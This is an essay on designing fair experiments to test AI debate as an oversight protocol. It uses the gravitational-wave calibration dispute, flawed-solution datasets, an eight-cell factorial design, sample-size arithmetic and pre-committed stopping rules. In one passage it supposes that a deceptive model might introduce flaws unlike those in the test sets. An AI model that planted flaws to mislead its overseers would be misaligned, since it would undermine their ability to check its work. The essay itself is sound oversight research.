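A psychologist should worry if a finding appears with only one measure, because the hypothesis was supposed to be about people in general. But an oversight protocol that works under only one set of rules can still be useful, since a developer can adopt those rules.

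### When only success proves competence

All of this assumes that researchers can recognise a competent judge. The sociologist Harry Collins described how hard this can be in his study of the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting about seven a day with a large aluminium bar. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten describes the difficulty that Collins called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and they don't yet know whether that is seven waves a day or none.

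Debate research risks the same circular reasoning. If defenders count a judge as competent only when debate helps that judge, they will attribute every failure to an incompetent judge, so none can count as evidence against debate.

Physicists tried to escape the circle by calibrating their detectors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and could detect the pulses with their own method of analysis but not with Weber's. They also analyzed their data with his method, in case their own had hidden gravitational waves, and still found none.

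Collins replied that calibration works only if the artificial signal affects the detector as a real one would. A pulse applied to one end of a bar might not act like a wave passing through all of it. His point was that physicists had to agree on what counted as a fair calibration. On his Cardiff University page, he denies arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. The need for agreement on calibration is a good reason for defenders and critics of debate to agree on their checks before they know the results.

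Physicists now have an accepted detection of gravitational waves, so they can judge later experiments by their outcomes (Collins 2016, *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*). Debate researchers have no equally accepted success on tasks where the judge sees everything, so they still need calibration.

### Solutions with known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such an experiment. Its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have checked, and the experts also marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones.

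A team can use these solutions for two checks that involve no debate:

- **Does the critic find real flaws?** The team shows it a flawed solution and compares its criticism with the expert's.
- **Does the judge recognise real flaws?** The team shows it some solutions with the expert's criticism and others with an invented one. A competent judge accepts the expert's and rejects the invented one.

A critic or judge can pass or fail these checks whether or not debate works, so the checks avoid circular reasoning. One of the programming tasks is already close to such a check for judges. It gives the judge a program and an argument about whether the program is correct, and the judge has to say whether the argument reaches the right conclusion.

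The marked errors matter because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaws. They also tested models on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault only 40 per cent of the time and the human experts 26 per cent, so some of these faults may be too ambiguous to use for calibration.

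The labels also help explain why a debate failed. When a judge approves a flawed solution, the critic is at fault if it never mentioned the real error, and the judge is at fault if it dismissed a correct description of that error. If judges reject flawed solutions only because of invented errors, even a high score is poor evidence that debate exposes lies.

Collins's worry about artificial signals applies here too. Models or experts wrote some of the flaws deliberately, and Recchia and colleagues accept that a deceptive model might introduce different ones. They also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the easier flaws may be too obvious for newer models, or those models may have been trained on the datasets.

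Researchers can partly address these worries by using flaws from more than one source. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) provides 237 reasoning traces labelled with the first mistake, including 24 that reach the right answer despite an error. However, people labelled only 174 of the traces, and the labels for the other 63 come from an exchange in which one language model challenged another's annotations. Using those 63 to calibrate a debate experiment would bring back some of the circularity, because it would assume that a debate between models had produced correct labels.

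*Tampered ML* (2026) uses a task closer to what a developer would want to oversee. Models choose between two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one of which contains a planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which version came first. This order effect makes a judge unreliable for experiments, whatever effect debate has on it.

### Eight versions of one experiment

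Suppose debate has done no better than consultancy in several experiments on science problems. Defenders of debate blame weak debaters, untrained judges and bad rules. To test all three explanations, a team collects new solutions, half of them flawed. A proposer defends each solution, a critic attacks it, and a small model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends the solution without a critic.

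The team runs every combination of these conditions:

| | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | A model that finds fewer than half of the expert-marked flaws | A model that finds at least 80 per cent of them |
| Judges | The small model as it is | The same model after training to recognise sound criticisms |
| Rules | The critic speaks last, at any length | Each message has a 150-word limit, and both sides make their final statements at the same time |

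Two choices under each of three headings give eight combinations, or cells. In each cell the team measures debate's gain, which is the judge's accuracy after debate minus its accuracy after consultancy with the same models. The trained judge has to judge the consultancies too, because otherwise the gain would include the benefit of a better judge as well as that of debate.

Before the run, the team publishes how it will interpret each pattern:

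| Where debate gains about ten points | What was at fault in the earlier failures |
|---|---|
| Only in the four cells with strong debaters | The debaters |
| Only in the four cells with trained judges | The judges |
| Only in the four cells with the new rules | The rules |
| Only where all three conditions are favourable | A combination, so debate needs all three |
| In all eight cells | Something that nobody listed |
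| In none of them | The core idea, at least for questions like these |

The last row applies only if the models pass their checks. If training doesn't help the judge recognise sound criticisms, the experiment hasn't tested whether a lack of training was to blame. The strong critic must also be better than the judge at spotting flawed solutions. A pilot should show that judges get about 70 per cent right after consultancy, because a judge who already gets 95 per cent right can't gain ten points.

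Real results will probably be less tidy. For example, strong debaters might make up for an untrained judge, so that debate fails only when the debaters are weak and the judge is untrained. The team can detect this because it runs every combination. If it started from a version that worked and changed one condition at a time, debate would keep succeeding, and the team would wrongly reject both excuses.

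### The price of an answer

Testing eight cells takes far more data than making one comparison. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time after consultancy and 80 per cent after debate. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of judgements needed under each protocol is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

A single comparison therefore takes about 580 judgements. But to blame the judges, the team has to show that debate's gain is larger with trained judges than with untrained ones. Each gain is itself a difference between two uncertain scores. If the gain is zero with untrained judges and ten points with trained ones, the calculation includes four groups instead of two:

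n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 620

The rules of debate don't affect a consultant, so the eight cells can share four baselines. That makes twelve groups of 620 judgements, or about 7,400 in total. Recchia and colleagues paid people $17.50 a question in their confirmation-bias study. At that rate, the judging would cost about $130,000, while a single comparison would cost $10,000. Model judges would be much cheaper.

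The team could save money by averaging over cells, since half of them have trained judges. This works well if training the judge helps equally in every cell. But if debate gains ten points in only one of the four cells with trained judges, the average gain across those four is 2.5 points, which a small experiment would easily miss.

These figures are rough. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces the number needed, while having each person judge many questions increases it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the same questions for both protocols and found a gain of 14 points in two of its pairings. The 95 per cent interval was about 10 to 18 points with 976 programming tasks and 6 to 23 with 120 puzzles. If the debaters are trained, the team also needs several training runs in each cell, because it can learn little about how the next run would turn out from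 hundreds of verdicts on one trained model.

A team may be able to avoid running all eight cells by starting with the one where all three conditions are favourable. If debate gains nothing there, none of the three excuses explains the result, and the team has little reason to run the other seven. Because that decision depends on a single result, the test should have a better than four-in-five chance of detecting a real gain. Raising the chance to nine in ten takes about 390 judgements under each protocol. If debate succeeds, the team can run the remaining cells to find out why.

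### Promises made before the run

A good design can still leave room for argument afterwards, so both sides should write down some commitments in advance.

Before the experiment, defenders of the core idea should list every excuse they might use if it fails, along with the check that would support each one. If they think the problems may be too hard to explain in 150 words, they should say so while the team can still change the limit. An excuse they think of later may be correct, but it should only justify a new experiment, not cancel the result. Otherwise, five failed experiments that share an unlisted flaw could leave the core idea almost as probable as one did.

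The team should put as much effort into the baseline as into debate. Wells and colleagues acknowledged working harder on their debate prompts, and the results with the Qwen judges show how much a baseline can improve when its instructions change. The team could make the same number of attempts at the prompts for each protocol, or let a sceptic write the consultancy prompts.

Debate also uses more computing power, because it has an extra speaker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a preliminary check in which a second consultant wrote and defended its own answer. Scores didn't reliably improve for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one, so extra computing power probably doesn't explain the larger pairing's gain from debate.

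Critics and defenders should design the test together (adversarial collaboration). Critics, too, have to say beforehand how large a gain would persuade them, so that if debate gains ten points in the most favourable cell, they don't then say it needed to gain fifteen. In the dispute over gravitational waves, Collins thought that no single result was decisive, and that an unusually forceful paper by one of Weber's critics turned opinion against Weber. Agreeing in advance makes the outcome depend less on who writes the most forceful paper.

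Finally, defenders and funders should name a result that would reduce their support. "No significant gain" is a poor choice, because small experiments often miss real gains. With 290 judgements under each protocol, an observed gain of five points has a 95 per cent interval from about minus two to plus twelve. That neither establishes a gain nor rules out the ten points that defenders predicted, so the team should collect more data. A better commitment would be:

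> If the models pass their checks and results from the most favourable cell rule out a ten-point gain on two separate sets of questions, defenders will lower the probability they assign to the core idea from 60 per cent to below 30, and the funder will halve its spending on this version of debate.

One objection is that fixed stopping points make researchers abandon new ideas too early. If astronomers had agreed in 1600 to give up on Copernicus's theory after fifty years without seeing the stars shift, they would have rejected a true theory.

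But the astronomers' instruments could not have detected a shift that small. The commitment above takes effect only after the team has shown that its critic can find flaws, its judge can recognise them and its sample is large enough. An experiment that fails those checks doesn't count towards the stopping point. The commitment also reduces support without ending it.

A ten-point threshold would still penalise a protocol that reliably gains six points, even if later work could have doubled the gain. Defenders of the protocol who expect slow progress should therefore argue for a lower threshold before the run, and accept that detecting a six-point gain takes nearly three times as many judgements as detecting a ten-point gain.
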